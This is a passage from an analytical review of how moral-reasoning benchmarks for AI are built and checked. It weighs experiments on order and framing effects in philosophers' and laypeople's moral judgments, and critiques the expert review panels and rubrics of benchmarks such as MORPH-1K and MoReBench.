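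Their broader conclusion is more secure. Nobody could have predicted without experiments which of these effects philosophers would resist, so a claim that training protects a reviewer has to name the particular influence and cite evidence about it. A philosopher's ability to ignore the word "killed" does not help much if the benchmark builder is mainly worried about the order of the pairs.

### Judgments about what counts

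Most of these experiments asked for an overall judgment of an act. An irrelevance label concerns only whether a feature counts for or against the act, and order and framing may affect that judgment less. Philip Stratton-Lake predicted this when defending W. D. Ross, who thought we can know which facts count for or against an act even when we cannot know what we ought to do overall. Stratton-Lake found it hard to imagine anyone denying that killing an innocent person counts against an act, whatever the order of the cases.

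In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2019) tested this question in six experiments with 98 to 320 participants each. The participants were British residents who took paid surveys online, and at most about 18% in any experiment had studied some philosophy at university. (In one experiment, the count of 17 out of 98 includes people who had studied psychology.) The results are therefore about laypeople and may not hold for ethicists.

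Whether the agent was "you" or a stranger made no detectable difference. In the disease problem, the wording affected people's preferences, as usual. When the safe program was described in terms of saving people, 66% chose it, compared with about 20% when it was described in terms of deaths. The same people then judged whether particular facts counted for or against each program. Only one of their four answers shifted significantly with the wording, the one about the 400 people the safe program would not save. When the wording was that these people would die, 92% agreed that this counted against the program, compared with 74% when the wording was that they would not be saved. The wording therefore shifted judgments of relevance by at most 18 percentage points, compared with about 46 points for preferences.

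The order experiments were less reassuring. In the last of them, Andow asked whether saving five people was "at least one moral reason" to divert the trolley. Agreement was 93% among those who saw the switch case first, but 75% among those who had just read about pushing somebody off a bridge. The second group was also less likely to agree that the bystander's death was a reason against diverting it (78%, compared with 90%). Two earlier versions of the experiment showed similar but weaker trends.

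People were also inconsistent between cases. In an experiment where everyone judged both a pushing case and the switch case, 20% agreed that saving five lives counted in favour of acting in one case but not the other, and 17% did the same with the bystander's death. Some of them may have misread the question or answered it as if it were about permissibility. Andow doubts that this explains all of the inconsistency, partly because three different wordings gave similar results.

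He concludes cautiously that framing has only minor effects on judgments of relevance and that critics now need to provide evidence of larger ones. That is fair for the disease problem, but an 18-point drop in agreement that saving five lives is a reason to act does not seem minor. He also notes that his questions were easy, since almost everyone should recognise that deaths matter. Whether it matters that Anika is a nurse is much less obvious, and he suspects that judgments in subtler cases would be less stable.

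### Rini's objection about familiar cases

Rini argues that the experiments on philosophers do not show what they seem to show, though she takes no position on whether philosophers are experts. She reasons that somebody who has taught the trolley problem for years already has an answer and can simply repeat it. We should therefore expect order to have no effect on such a person, even if order misled them when they first met the problem decades ago. Some philosophers' answers did shift, and that shift needs explaining.

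She considers four explanations. Some participants may not have been real experts. Some may have rushed and failed to recognise the cases. Some may never have formed an opinion, and picked an answer because the survey required one. Some may have opinions that change from one occasion to the next. Only the last would threaten the expertise defence, and only if those philosophers wrongly thought their opinions were settled. Philosophers who know they waver about the trolley problem would not base a theory on their latest reaction to it.

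Rini wrote mainly about the 2012 and 2013 studies, and the 2015 experiment partly answers her. Nearly all its philosophers had doctorates, and those who knew the problems were no less affected than the others. Participants who had to stop and reflect were also affected, which makes haste a weaker explanation. Most importantly, philosophers who said their opinions had been stable were no less affected, and Rini had said this kind of evidence was missing.

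The evidence from philosophers who claimed a stable opinion is not conclusive. There were about 200 of them, too few to detect a modest reduction in order or framing effects, and they made the claim after judging the cases, when they may have wanted to seem consistent. Rini would prefer to question the same philosophers on two occasions, record their confidence, and let them answer "not sure".

The 2015 experiment let participants rate an act as neither good nor bad, but gave them no way to say they had no opinion. Adding a "not sure" option might make a real difference to the results, since nearly a quarter of philosophers did not take a side on the switch case in the 2020 PhilPapers survey.

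Rini also notes that most philosophers may be unaffected. She estimates that 42% of philosophers and 34% of ethics specialists in the 2012 study shifted in their endorsement of the doctrine of double effect. These figures are differences between groups, so they are minimums, like the 30% figure for ethics professors in 2015. She accepts that the unaffected majority is little comfort, because no philosopher can tell by introspection whether they belong to it. Benchmark builders likewise cannot tell which of the reviewers they hire are unaffected.

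Even if her argument from familiarity is right, it does not apply to reviewers of new items. An ethicist may have a settled view about distance but will not have one about a new case like Anika's. If experienced philosophers' judgments are stable because they rely on answers they already hold, their judgments of unfamiliar pairs could be less stable than the trolley results suggest.

### Kauppinen's defence of philosophical practice

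Kauppinen's main objection is that the surveys leave out the context in which philosophers use invented cases. Judith Jarvis Thomson used the switch case to test the idea that it is always wrong to do harm to prevent more of it. Her readers knew which principle was at stake and which other cases supported it. Survey participants get one case after another without knowing why their answers matter. Kauppinen admits that he would probably finish such a survey as quickly as possible.

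An ethicist who reviews a paired case has one advantage over a survey participant, because the label gives the hypothesis that a particular feature should make no moral difference. In other respects, the reviewer's position resembles the participant's. The pairs may come from dozens of unrelated topics, and a reviewer with 300 of them might also be distracted.

He also argues that philosophers do not trust their first reactions but compare them with principles, give little weight to the ones they feel unsure about, and publish their arguments for hostile colleagues to attack. If someone objected to pushing a man but not to dropping him through a trapdoor, colleagues would soon demand a relevant difference. This seems a good description of moral philosophy at its best. Studies of laypeople by Jennifer Wright and others support part of it, since order had less effect on judgments people felt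 confident about. But his defence applies only to conclusions that have been through all this criticism, and a reviewer's approval of a benchmark item has not been through any of it unless the builder arranges for reviewers to give reasons and read each other's objections.

Kauppinen doubts that any experiment could properly test philosophers' skill at judging cases. He suggests relying instead on our own assessment of their work, or perhaps on peer review. This makes his position hard to refute, but it also leaves a benchmark builder with little independent evidence that a particular reviewer's judgments are sound.

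Kauppinen's explanation of the order effects is more useful. Schwitzgebel and Cushman think people judge the first case and then adjust their judgment of the second to match. Kauppinen thinks the first case draws people's attention to a particular reason. Reading the footbridge case first makes the wrong of harming somebody vivid, and it stays vivid when they read the switch case. Reading the switch case first highlights the number of lives saved, but most people's objection to pushing is too strong for this to change their judgment.

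Both accounts predict that judgments about the switch case will shift more than judgments about the footbridge case. Andow's results only partly fit Kauppinen's account. After the footbridge case, people were less likely to count the five lives as a reason to divert the trolley, as Kauppinen might expect, but they were no more likely to count the bystander's death as a reason against it. However, Andow asked whether each fact was a reason at all, so the death could have felt like a weightier reason without more people counting it as one.

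If Kauppinen is right, the effect comes from considering too few cases at a time, and a careful person can correct it. He recommends comparing the switch case with both the footbridge case and simple rescues, where one can save either one person or several. Kamm and Thomson compare cases this way.

### Reading both versions side by side

Reviewers of a paired case can follow that advice more closely than survey participants did. In the trolley experiments, people rated each case before they saw the next. A reviewer can compare both versions side by side and answer a direct question about the difference between them. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement, so the 30-point shift among ethics professors is not an estimate of how often reviewers' approvals would change.

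Side-by-side reading should help most with wording, because somebody who sees "200 of 800 people will be saved" next to "600 of 800 people will die" can check that the facts match. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants saw the two wordings in different stories with different numbers, so they could not make this check.

It is less clear how much direct comparison helps with moral weight. The questions about principles provide some evidence, because they asked people to compare two ways of causing harm. In the 2015 study, the order of the cases did not change philosophers' answers about double effect, but the choice of example did change their answers about personal harm. Direct comparison may therefore reduce the influence of order without removing the influence of whatever the reviewer has just read. Order could also still matter when two versions appear on the same page, since reviewers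 have to read one of them first.

### What counterbalancing can fix

Counterbalancing means giving different reviewers the material in different orders, so that no single order affects all the results. For paired cases, half the reviewers would read one version first and half the other. The benchmark builder should also shuffle the pairs, because an earlier pair may influence a later one.

About 26% of the ethics professors would have rated the two acts equally if all of them had seen the switch case first, and about 56% if all had seen it second. Showing each order to half of them would give a figure of around 41%. There is no reason to treat 41% as the correct answer, but the builder's choice of order would no longer determine the result, and the gap between the two halves would show that the judgment was unstable. A pair with a gap like that should probably not carry an irrelevance label.

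Few benchmark builders could afford enough ethicists to measure the gap between orders for every pair, but they can check whether order affects one reviewer's judgments overall. If the reviewer judges 300 pairs, with 150 in each order, a difference of more than about 11 percentage points in approval rates is unlikely to be chance. The builder must define the orders by content, for example by whether the version with the more shocking act comes first. If the builder labels the versions A and B at random, the order effects will tend to cancel out and the reviewer will look more consistent than they are.

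A more direct check is to show the reviewer some of the same pairs a few weeks later, half in the original order and half reversed. If the reviewer's judgments change mainly on the reversed pairs, order is probably the cause. If they change equally often in both halves, they are unstable for some other reason. This is close to the repeated questioning that Rini recommends, although a reviewer who remembers their earlier answers may repeat them.

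Counterbalancing does not correct for the effects of wording that every reviewer reads. If all of them read on the form that "her occupation" has changed, they may all overlook the same problem in both orders. To detect that, the builder would have to describe the varied feature differently to different reviewers, as Horvath and Wiegmann did when they told some participants about the swimmers and others about the fisherman.

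## How philosophers' judgments compare with laypeople's

Laypeople are cheaper reviewers than ethicists, so a benchmark builder needs to know whether ethicists review items any better. Researchers have compared how well the two groups notice morally relevant details and, less directly, how their verdicts differ.

### Finding the features that matter

The most relevant experiment, in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), used 12 new cases that hide morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it would suit a rescue cat. The day is warm, a train is audible outside, and Ethan is slim and tall. Boxes and bags cover the floors, and the three young children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports all this to his boss, who tells him not to tell anyone else. The case never mentions neglect, so readers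 have to recognize the possibility themselves.

Respondents listed up to five morally relevant features of each case and divided 100 points among them by importance. They then explained why each feature mattered, said what the character should do, and named any further information that would help.

The researchers recruited 12 philosophers through their own professional networks. All worked in university philosophy departments and had expertise in analytic moral philosophy. Each answered three cases, and the researchers kept the best of the three responses to each case, judging partly by philosophical sophistication and depth. The 12 responses they kept came from nine philosophers, seven of whom had doctorates. The researchers also recruited 22 laypeople on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and picked the best lay response to each case. Six language models answered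 the cases too.

Another 586 people from Prolific then judged the responses. They read two responses to the same case and said which was better on each of the five tasks. The researchers expected the philosophers to do better, but found no significant difference between philosophers and laypeople on any task.

They analysed the choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each group a score β. The chance that an assessor prefers a response from group i to one from group j is:

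P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

Laypeople's score is fixed at zero. Philosophers scored 0.10 on drawing clear moral conclusions, the highest of any group, but assessors would still prefer a philosopher's response to a layperson's only about 52% of the time. The assessors could tell some responses apart, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, scored −0.35 on identifying relevant features. At that score, they would prefer a layperson's response to the model's about 59% of the time. Scores as close to zero as −0.14 were statistically significant, so a large preference for the philosophers' responses would probably have been detected.

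However, the assessors' thousands of comparisons covered only 24 texts, one by a philosopher and one by a layperson for each case. More comparisons of the same texts cannot show how other philosophers would have done, and nine different philosophers might have scored noticeably better or worse.

The selection of responses also favoured the laypeople. If each of the 22 laypeople answered three cases, as in the researchers' first experiment, they wrote five or six responses per case, while the philosophers wrote three. If both groups were equally good, a layperson would still write the best response to a case about 65% of the time (5.5 out of 8.5). The typical philosopher may therefore be better than the typical layperson, and for a builder who has to use whatever the reviewers write, that matters more than which group wrote the best response.

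Laypeople also judged the quality of the responses, and they may not value the points a philosopher raises. In one case, Julian's family orders octopus for his grandmother's 80th birthday, a week after he finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. A philosopher might point out that this octopus is already dead and ask whether refusing to eat it would do any good. An assessor who thinks the only real issue is the grandmother's feelings may prefer a response that says so. But people can often recognise a good point that they would not have thought of, so lay assessors can still be of some use in judging philosophers.

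The assessors also did not agree especially well with one another. In the first experiment, which used 12 published cases and a similar group of assessors, an average of 72% chose the more popular response. With eight to twelve assessors per comparison, random choices would have produced an average of 61% to 64%.

Ethicists would not be redundant even if the two groups tied in pairwise ratings, because each group may notice features of a case that the other misses. Suppose a layperson notices features A, B and C, and a philosopher notices B, C and D. Both find three features, but a benchmark builder who asks only laypeople may never hear about D. To measure what an ethicist adds, which pairwise ratings cannot show, researchers would have to count the relevant features that philosophers mention and a group of laypeople misses.

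Listing features is also a slightly different task from reviewing a label. Someone who can list only five features may leave out one that they would count if asked about it directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether reviewers would spot an unintended difference between two versions than of how they would judge the feature that was varied.

### A newspaper ethicist and a language model

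Danica Dillion and colleagues compared a language model's advice with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to the summary in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), lay participants rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o above advice from a representative sample of people on qualities that included trustworthiness and correctness. They also rated it above Appiah's. A possible problem is that some of the columns may have appeared before the model's training data ended.

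Meincke and colleagues avoided this by giving GPT-4, an older model, 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They showed it one of Appiah's replies so that the styles would be similar. When laypeople were asked which advice was more useful, without knowing its source, they chose GPT-4's 60% of the time. A panel of academics and clergy chose it 55% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison. Given the margin of error, the panel's true figure could be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so the experts could have had a clear preference either way.

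The ratings reflect both the quality of the advice and the quality of the writing, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, so an adviser who writes clearly and sounds sympathetic may get high ratings for a bad recommendation. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises the same problem about a related experiment, in which people compared GPT-4's moral reasoning with that of undergraduates.

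Knowing who gave the advice also affects how people judge it. In a larger experiment with laypeople, 53.7% of choices favoured GPT-4's advice when participants didn't know the sources, but only 46.8% did when they knew. The advice was the same, so knowing that an expert wrote it apparently made it seem more useful. Readers of a benchmark may similarly find a label more convincing because an ethicist approved it, without considering whether the label is right.

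Ratings like these measure how useful or convincing readers find a piece of advice, which matters for a columnist, whose job is to help readers. They are weak evidence that the advice is correct, and even weaker evidence that the adviser could tell whether a nurse owes her relatives more care than other people owe theirs.

Appiah is also only one philosopher, so outscoring him is not the same as outscoring ethicists in general. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a similar point about MedEthEx, an early computer program that learned from one medical ethicist's answers to sample cases. The program was meant only to approximate what that ethicist would say, and other medical ethicists could disagree.

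### Verdicts on the same cases

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich's experiments with the word "you" also allow a rough comparison of verdicts. If we average over the two wordings and assume that about equal numbers read each, 77% of the philosophers and 78% of Nadelhoffer and Feltz's undergraduates thought it permissible to throw the switch. In the story about Jim and the captives, about 23% of philosophers and 36% of undergraduates thought shooting was obligatory, but the samples were so small that this gap could easily be due to chance.

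Kneer and Viehoff (2025), in *Partial Aggregation*, claim that experts' judgments usually differ little from laypeople's, both in ethics and elsewhere in philosophy. Much of the ethics research they cite tested whether philosophers are prone to bias, but two groups can be equally biased and still give different verdicts. Their own experiments tested only laypeople, on a question that moral philosophers disagree about.

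Suppose a hospital can either save ten people from fatal appendicitis or treat a larger number of people for a minor condition. A consequentialist who adds up the benefits must conclude that enough minor treatments outweigh saving the ten. Many philosophers reject this when the condition is a brief migraine, although they agree that preventing a thousand cases of paraplegia can outweigh preventing one death. They defend partial aggregation, which lets smaller benefits together outweigh a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size.

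Kneer and Viehoff asked 77 people in the United States how many patients with a less serious condition a hospital would need to cure to justify choosing them over ten patients with a more serious one. Participants could enter a number or say that no number would be enough.

| More serious condition | Less serious condition | "No number is enough" |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal appendicitis | Benign brain growth causing constant headaches | 68% |
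| Fatal appendicitis | Knee damage | 82% |
| Fatal appendicitis | Pea-sized cyst on the hand | 94% |
| Brain growth | Knee damage | 56% |
| Brain growth | Cyst | 82% |
| Knee damage | Cyst | 86% |

Of the participants, 58% refused to give a number in some comparisons but not others, as partial aggregation would suggest, and 39% refused in all six. Only 3%, or about two people, always gave a number. Philosophers' views probably differ, since about 31% of those in the 2020 PhilPapers survey endorsed consequentialism. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and not every consequentialist simply adds up benefits. Ticking "no number" was also easier than working one out, which may have made refusals more common.

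Kamm's judgment about a related example is very close to an irrelevance label. You have enough medicine to save either A or B from a fatal illness, and if you save B, the leftover medicine will cure C's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat is too trivial to decide who lives, so A and B should still get an equal chance, for instance by a coin flip. A consequentialist would save B and cure the sore throat. On some theories of partial aggregation, the sore throat also breaks the tie. If a benchmark builder paired versions of the case with and without the sore throat and labeled the difference irrelevant, Kamm could approve the label and a consequentialist would reject it.

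*Fair Chances vs. Better Outcomes in Complex Moral Trade-Offs* (2026) reports similar choices by laypeople. In the snake-bite case, two people will die without an antidote and there is only enough for one, but saving a particular one of them also lets you treat a third person's headache. In the ambulance case, two drivers in separate accidents face paralysis, and a second person at one of the accidents has a lesser injury. In the drone case, five civilians will die wherever you shoot down a terrorist's drone, but one of the two buildings it could hit is special.

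| Case | Small extra benefit | Flip a coin | Larger extra benefit | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake bite | Curing a mild headache | 65% | Curing a disease that causes weekly headaches | 37% |
| Ambulance | Treating a bruised ankle | About 50% | Saving a finger | About 33% |
| Drone | Sparing a beautiful garden | 54% | Sparing a landmark | 18% |

When the extra benefit is a cure for a mild headache, most laypeople side with Kamm, but about a third do not. A benchmark builder who consulted either philosophers or laypeople would therefore learn that this label is disputed. Many laypeople who would ignore a headache would not ignore a lost finger, so they seem to have a threshold, and a builder cannot safely use one label for every "small extra benefit".

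In the drone case, more than 91% of participants said that the two groups of civilians had equally strong claims to be saved, even in the landmark version, where 82% chose a building instead of flipping a coin. A detail can therefore affect what people think should happen while leaving everyone's claims equally strong. If reviewers were asked only whether the people in both versions had equal claims, most of these participants would have said yes, and the review would have missed the landmark's effect on their verdict.

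### When philosophers and the public disagree

An ethicist who approves a label that most laypeople reject may have seen something they missed, or may be defending a favourite theory. How a benchmark builder should respond depends partly on how philosophers ought to relate to public moral opinion. Mintz-Woo sorts the possible views on this into three groups.

One view is that it matters little how philosophers' moral judgments compare with laypeople's. On this view, philosophers can form their moral views without consulting the public, except perhaps to check how people use words, and the public does not particularly need to know what philosophers think. A benchmark builder who agrees could ignore what laypeople say about an item's label.

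Another view is that philosophers can learn from the public. Avner de Shalit argues that they should seek out people's ideas and weigh them alongside philosophical theories, in what he calls a public reflective equilibrium. On this view, the laypeople's objections give the ethicist a reason to look at the pair again. Mintz-Woo warns, however, that the people a philosopher happens to consult may not be representative.

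On the remaining family of views, the public can learn from philosophers, such as Mintz-Woo's weak experts. The benchmark builder could then show laypeople the ethicist's reasons and ask them to judge the item again. This fits well with de Shalit's approach because the ethicist could also read the laypeople's reasons.

These answers don't show who is right when the disagreement persists. Kneer and Viehoff note that theorists may describe a judgment as intuitive when they reached it by defending a theory. That would be a good reason to doubt the ethicist's judgment if only people who hold the theory share it. But philosophers who believe in adding up benefits can cast similar doubt on the public's answers. Derek Parfit and John Broome have argued that our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, so people may refuse to trade ten lives for any number of cysts partly because they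 cannot imagine a billion cysts.

A standard for deciding between the two sides has to be independent of both. If the builder defines the correct answer as the one most ethicists or most laypeople give, that group will be right by definition. Testing the explanations on questions that both sides answer the same way is more promising. For example, almost everyone agrees that preventing two billion headaches is better than preventing one billion if no one else is affected. If people's concern hardly increases with the number even there, that gives some support to what Parfit and Broome say about the cysts.

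Consistency is another possible standard. Someone might think that curing enough brain growths would outweigh saving ten lives, that curing enough damaged knees would outweigh curing those growths, and that curing enough cysts would outweigh curing those knees. The same person might also think that curing any number of cysts could not outweigh saving the ten lives. If "outweighs" is transitive, as "is taller than" is, these judgments cannot all be true.

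Critics often accuse partial aggregation of this kind of inconsistency, but at most 14% of the laypeople can have been inconsistent in this way. The rest gave no number when comparing knees with cysts, so they rejected a step in the chain. Supporters of partial aggregation can also deny that the steps combine. Alex Voorhoeve, for example, holds that whether a benefit counts depends on the strongest claim competing with it, so cysts might count against knees but not against lives. An inconsistency shows that at least one judgment is mistaken, but not which one.

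Giving each side the other's reasons would settle some disagreements. If a layperson points out that a character's training as a nurse may affect what she owes her relatives, and the ethicist who approved the label immediately withdraws the approval, the layperson probably noticed something the ethicist missed. The same applies in reverse. However, a fluent arguer can persuade people of something false, and ethicists get a lot of practice at arguing. A change of mind is therefore the strongest evidence when it follows a short, plain statement of the reason.

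Exchanging reasons may not help much with distance, because Singer and Kamm's supporters already know each other's arguments and still disagree.

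## Who sits on the review panels of moral benchmarks

The benchmark builders in this section hired experts, used a pair of reviewers or checked the items themselves. None of them had ethicists and laypeople exchange reasons about disputed items, and most published only a few sentences about who the reviewers were.

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the most detail in *MoReBench*. They paid 53 people to write and check scoring criteria for 1,000 moral dilemmas. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check details that a language model had added to the cases in their benchmark, MORPH-1K, which includes the case about Anika. Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) themselves audited 200 pairs of cases in *ProMoral-Bench*. The table compares these reviews with van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit of their altered Reddit dilemmas.

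| Source | Reviewers | What they checked | Items reviewed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | Two experts (training and recruitment not stated) | Whether added details were irrelevant | 30 of 1,000 cases | "Almost total agreement" (no figure) |
| Chiu and colleagues | 53 experts (source of recruits not stated) | Each other's scoring criteria | All 1,000 dilemmas | No agreement figure for the criteria; 0.75 for grading answers |
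| Thomas and colleagues | Three coauthors | Edited pairs, including their grammar and realism | All 200 pairs | No agreement figure in the main text |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Two reviewers | Whether edits kept the core conflict, among other checks | 100 altered dilemmas | 94% passed every check |

In the last column, 94% is the share of dilemmas that passed, whereas 0.75 is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce.

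### Two experts and 30 vignettes

GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the 1,000 vignettes in MORPH-1K and then edited them in two rounds. The first round added morally irrelevant details. The second added what Kilov and colleagues call "contextually irrelevant moral features", which might matter in other cases but supposedly don't in the one at hand. Anika's job as a nurse looks like one of these. An ethicist's help should be especially useful with these features, because the builder already knows that they sometimes matter.

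Two experts independently checked the edited vignettes by sequential sampling, a method in which reviewers judge items one at a time and stop once the result is clear enough. They stopped after 30 vignettes, having almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant. Kilov and colleagues do not say how clear the result had to be to stop, how the 30 vignettes were picked, or what instructions the experts received. They also do not say what the experts specialized in or whether they were among the paper's five authors.

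"Almost total" suggests that the experts disagreed at least once. The paper gives no example of a disagreement, though one would be useful, since a feature that divides two experts may well divide others.

The 30 vignettes the experts saw also cannot have covered the benchmark evenly, because they represent at most 30 of the 200 combinations of moral theme and social setting that Kilov and colleagues used to build it.

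An expert reviewing the published version of Anika's case had to judge eight additions in a single vignette. The edits make her a nurse and add a ticking clock, creaking chairs, cups touching the table, rustling paper, an aunt clearing her throat, a spoon tapping a glass and a soft sigh from Anika's mother. Most of these are obviously irrelevant, but the sigh is less clear. Anika objects that the family's custom pressures the same women into unpaid care work, and her mother, sighing during the argument, could easily be one of them. An expert judging all the additions together might overlook this.

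The prompt for the original vignettes asked for characters from varied cultural backgrounds. In one vignette, the Patels gather every New Year to hear a letter from their eldest relative. A reviewer who knows families like this might better understand the mother's sigh. Without information about the two experts, nobody can tell whether they were well placed to judge such details.

The review covered only one of the three kinds of noise in MORPH-1K. For the other two, Kilov and colleagues preceded the vignettes with Shaw and colleagues' distractor stories or with unrelated chats between real users and a chatbot. They paired the stories and chats with vignettes at random and do not describe any expert check of the combinations.

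### Fifty-three experts and a thousand rubrics

MoReBench uses rubrics rather than paired cases. Each dilemma's rubric lists at least 20 criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, and a language model checks answers against them. Writing a rubric still resembles reviewing an irrelevance label, because the writer has to decide which features of the case matter. According to the instructions, a good response does not highlight morally irrelevant factors.

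Chiu and colleagues looked for people with a doctorate relating to moral philosophy or equivalent experience. Of the 53 they hired, 34 (64.2%) had doctorates, but that figure includes JDs, the standard American law degree. The other 19 had a master's or bachelor's degree and professional experience relating to moral philosophy. Some of the 53 may therefore have had no graduate training in moral philosophy, in which case they were not ethicists in the sense used here. The researchers do not say in the section on recruitment where they found them.

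The panel's members were about 39 years old on average, and 73.6% were men. Just over half (54.7%) came from the United States, 17.0% from the United Kingdom and 11.3% from Canada. Two people came from India, two from Australia and one from each of five other countries.

One expert drafted each rubric and gave every criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert edited the draft, and the research team reviewed the result. If the experts shared the drafting equally, each wrote about 19 rubrics, with about 430 criteria in total.

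When editing the criteria, the second expert had to add missing ones, split any that tested two things at once, merge duplicates, and explain in a comment why a criterion was irrelevant or invalid before removing it. They also had to remove criteria that assumed a claim rejected by "a substantial portion of moral philosophers". This rule is close to asking whether any serious moral view rejects the claim, but it relies on the editor knowing what other philosophers think, and Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers often misjudge this.

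The second expert worked from the first one's draft, so their opinions were not independent. An editor given a list of 23 criteria may find it easier to improve their wording than to notice a consideration that both experts have overlooked. Chiu and colleagues do not report how often editors added or removed criteria, which would have given some idea of how much the experts disagreed.

Two experts judged whether answers from three language models to 100 dilemmas met each criterion, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.75. This doesn't show that the criteria were good, because the experts could agree on whether an answer met a bad criterion.

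The published rubric for a dilemma about a Himalayan expedition includes some doubtful criteria. Alex, a climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness, and the team's leader must decide whether to continue to the summit, where the team hopes to collect valuable medical data. One criterion rewards answers for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the dilemma only calls him the most reliable. Two graders would easily agree on whether an answer mentions his strength. Another criterion gives credit for conceding that continuing may show more respect for the advocacy of Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's friend. Many good answers would leave this out, especially if their writers thought respecting Maya's advice mattered little when Alex was already confused.

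Chiu and colleagues checked whether their rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote high-quality arguments for one conclusion and five others did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not significant. This suggests that the rubrics have no large bias toward one conclusion, although a test on 30 dilemmas could miss a small one. The test also provides little evidence about considerations that neither the rubric writers nor these 11 experts thought of, especially if all of them had similar training.

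### Whether the experts followed their instructions

The instructions required every criterion to be general enough that most good answers would meet it, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar (2026) checked this in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* because they suspected that narrow criteria had made language models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. The researchers they consider sceptics include Julia Haas and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that evaluating moral competence takes more than checking whether outputs are acceptable.

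Zhu and Lazar gave GPT-5.4 all 11,450 criteria from the 500 dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues made public. It judged each criterion separately against the generality requirement and proposed a new wording for those that failed. A second model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted or replaced the new wordings. The two models changed 5,043 criteria, or 44.0%. (Zhu and Lazar sometimes write "rubrics" where they mean criteria, so this is not the share of dilemmas with a faulty rubric.)

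Some of the changes look sensible. In a dilemma about a user who hesitates to take medication, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusing would leave "your therapist with an unclear path forward". A thoughtful answer could discuss the patient's health and freedom to choose without mentioning the therapist's difficulty. The new version requires the answer to address the practical implications of declining medication, including the effect on treatment options.

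The 44% figure depends heavily on the choice of judge. Zhu and Lazar also had three models judge the criteria for a random sample of 100 dilemmas. GPT-5.4, the strictest, failed 48% of the human criteria, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 failed 30%. All three models failed the same 23.8% and passed the same 42.8%, and they disagreed on the remaining third or so. The 23.8% is a more cautious estimate than the 44%. If that rate held for all 500 dilemmas, about 2,700 criteria would still have broken the rule after review by a second expert and the research team.

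Even the cautious estimate depends on the models' judgment. All three models passed a larger share of the criteria written by other language models than of those written by people. This could mean that the model-written criteria were better or that the judges preferred a familiar style. In the MORPH-1K paper, which Lazar also coauthored, Kilov and colleagues warn against using a language model to judge moral sensitivity, because researchers would first have to know that the judge has it. They compare this to students marking each other's homework. The warning arguably applies to the generality check too, because deciding what most good answers would mention seems to require some moral sensitivity.

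Zhu and Lazar do not report asking philosophers outside the original panel to repeat the check. Even a few ethicists could check a random sample of 200 criteria without knowing which the models had failed. If the ethicists failed about a quarter of the sample, it would be much harder to attribute the models' verdicts to their preferences in wording.

The new wordings raised the average score of 13 language models from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that overly narrow criteria had lowered the original scores. But broader criteria are easier to satisfy, so scores would probably have risen even if the original criteria had been fine. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, both passed 3,780 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that reward an answer for including something. This may mean that small models reason better than their original scores indicated, as Zhu and Lazar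 think, or that many of the new criteria are so easy that they don't separate good answers from mediocre ones.

Pairs of human and model criteria that make nearly the same point also suggest that the panel's writing was at fault. In a case about a student who wants to keep a German shepherd at college, the human criterion is whether the answer "honestly assesses" if a small dormitory room is "suitable and humane" for a large, active dog. The model's criterion is only whether the answer considers the dog's welfare and whether the campus would suit it. One answer met the model's criterion but not the human one. A grader could fail that answer for lacking honesty, for leaving out the small room or for not discussing whether the arrangement was humane, so the human criterion seems to break the instruction to test one thing at a time.

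Zhu and Lazar also looked for considerations that the panel had missed. They had 11 models write rubrics and compared these with the panel's for 100 dilemmas. They chose the dilemmas where the panel's rubrics seemed to contain the most points that the models lacked. Across the 11 comparisons, they counted 5,748 criteria found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the panel's.

This overstates how much the panel missed, partly because the models often wrote longer lists. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 averaged about 36 criteria per dilemma to the panel's 23, and had more than four times as many unique criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote about as many criteria as the panel, had 1.6 times as many unique ones. Also, nearly half of the models' extra criteria concerned practical wisdom or how an answer is framed, such as whether it presents the dilemma in a balanced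 way, rather than new features of the case.

But some of the omissions are substantive. One dilemma asks whether a journalist should write a tribute to a band whose singer faces credible allegations. The human rubric included the point that the rest of the band may be blameless, but it left out a possible source of bias that GPT-5.4 included, the journalist's lifelong love of the band. Across the 11 comparisons, extra criteria about deception or manipulation appeared 185 times in the models' rubrics and 23 times in the panel's. Zhu and Lazar suggest that people could supervise rubrics written by models. Builders of paired cases could do something similar by asking a model to list ways the varied feature might matter and then asking ethicists which are plausible.

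### Authors who check their own items

Benchmark builders often review items themselves. Shaw and colleagues screened their own distractor stories, and Thomas and colleagues reviewed their own items for ETHICS-Contrast, the part of their benchmark most like a paired moral test. Thomas and colleagues made small edits to cases from the existing ETHICS dataset by adding a negation, swapping the people involved or changing the circumstances. The edit should leave the verdict unchanged in 100 of the 200 pairs, which in effect labels the edit irrelevant, and reverse it in the other 100.

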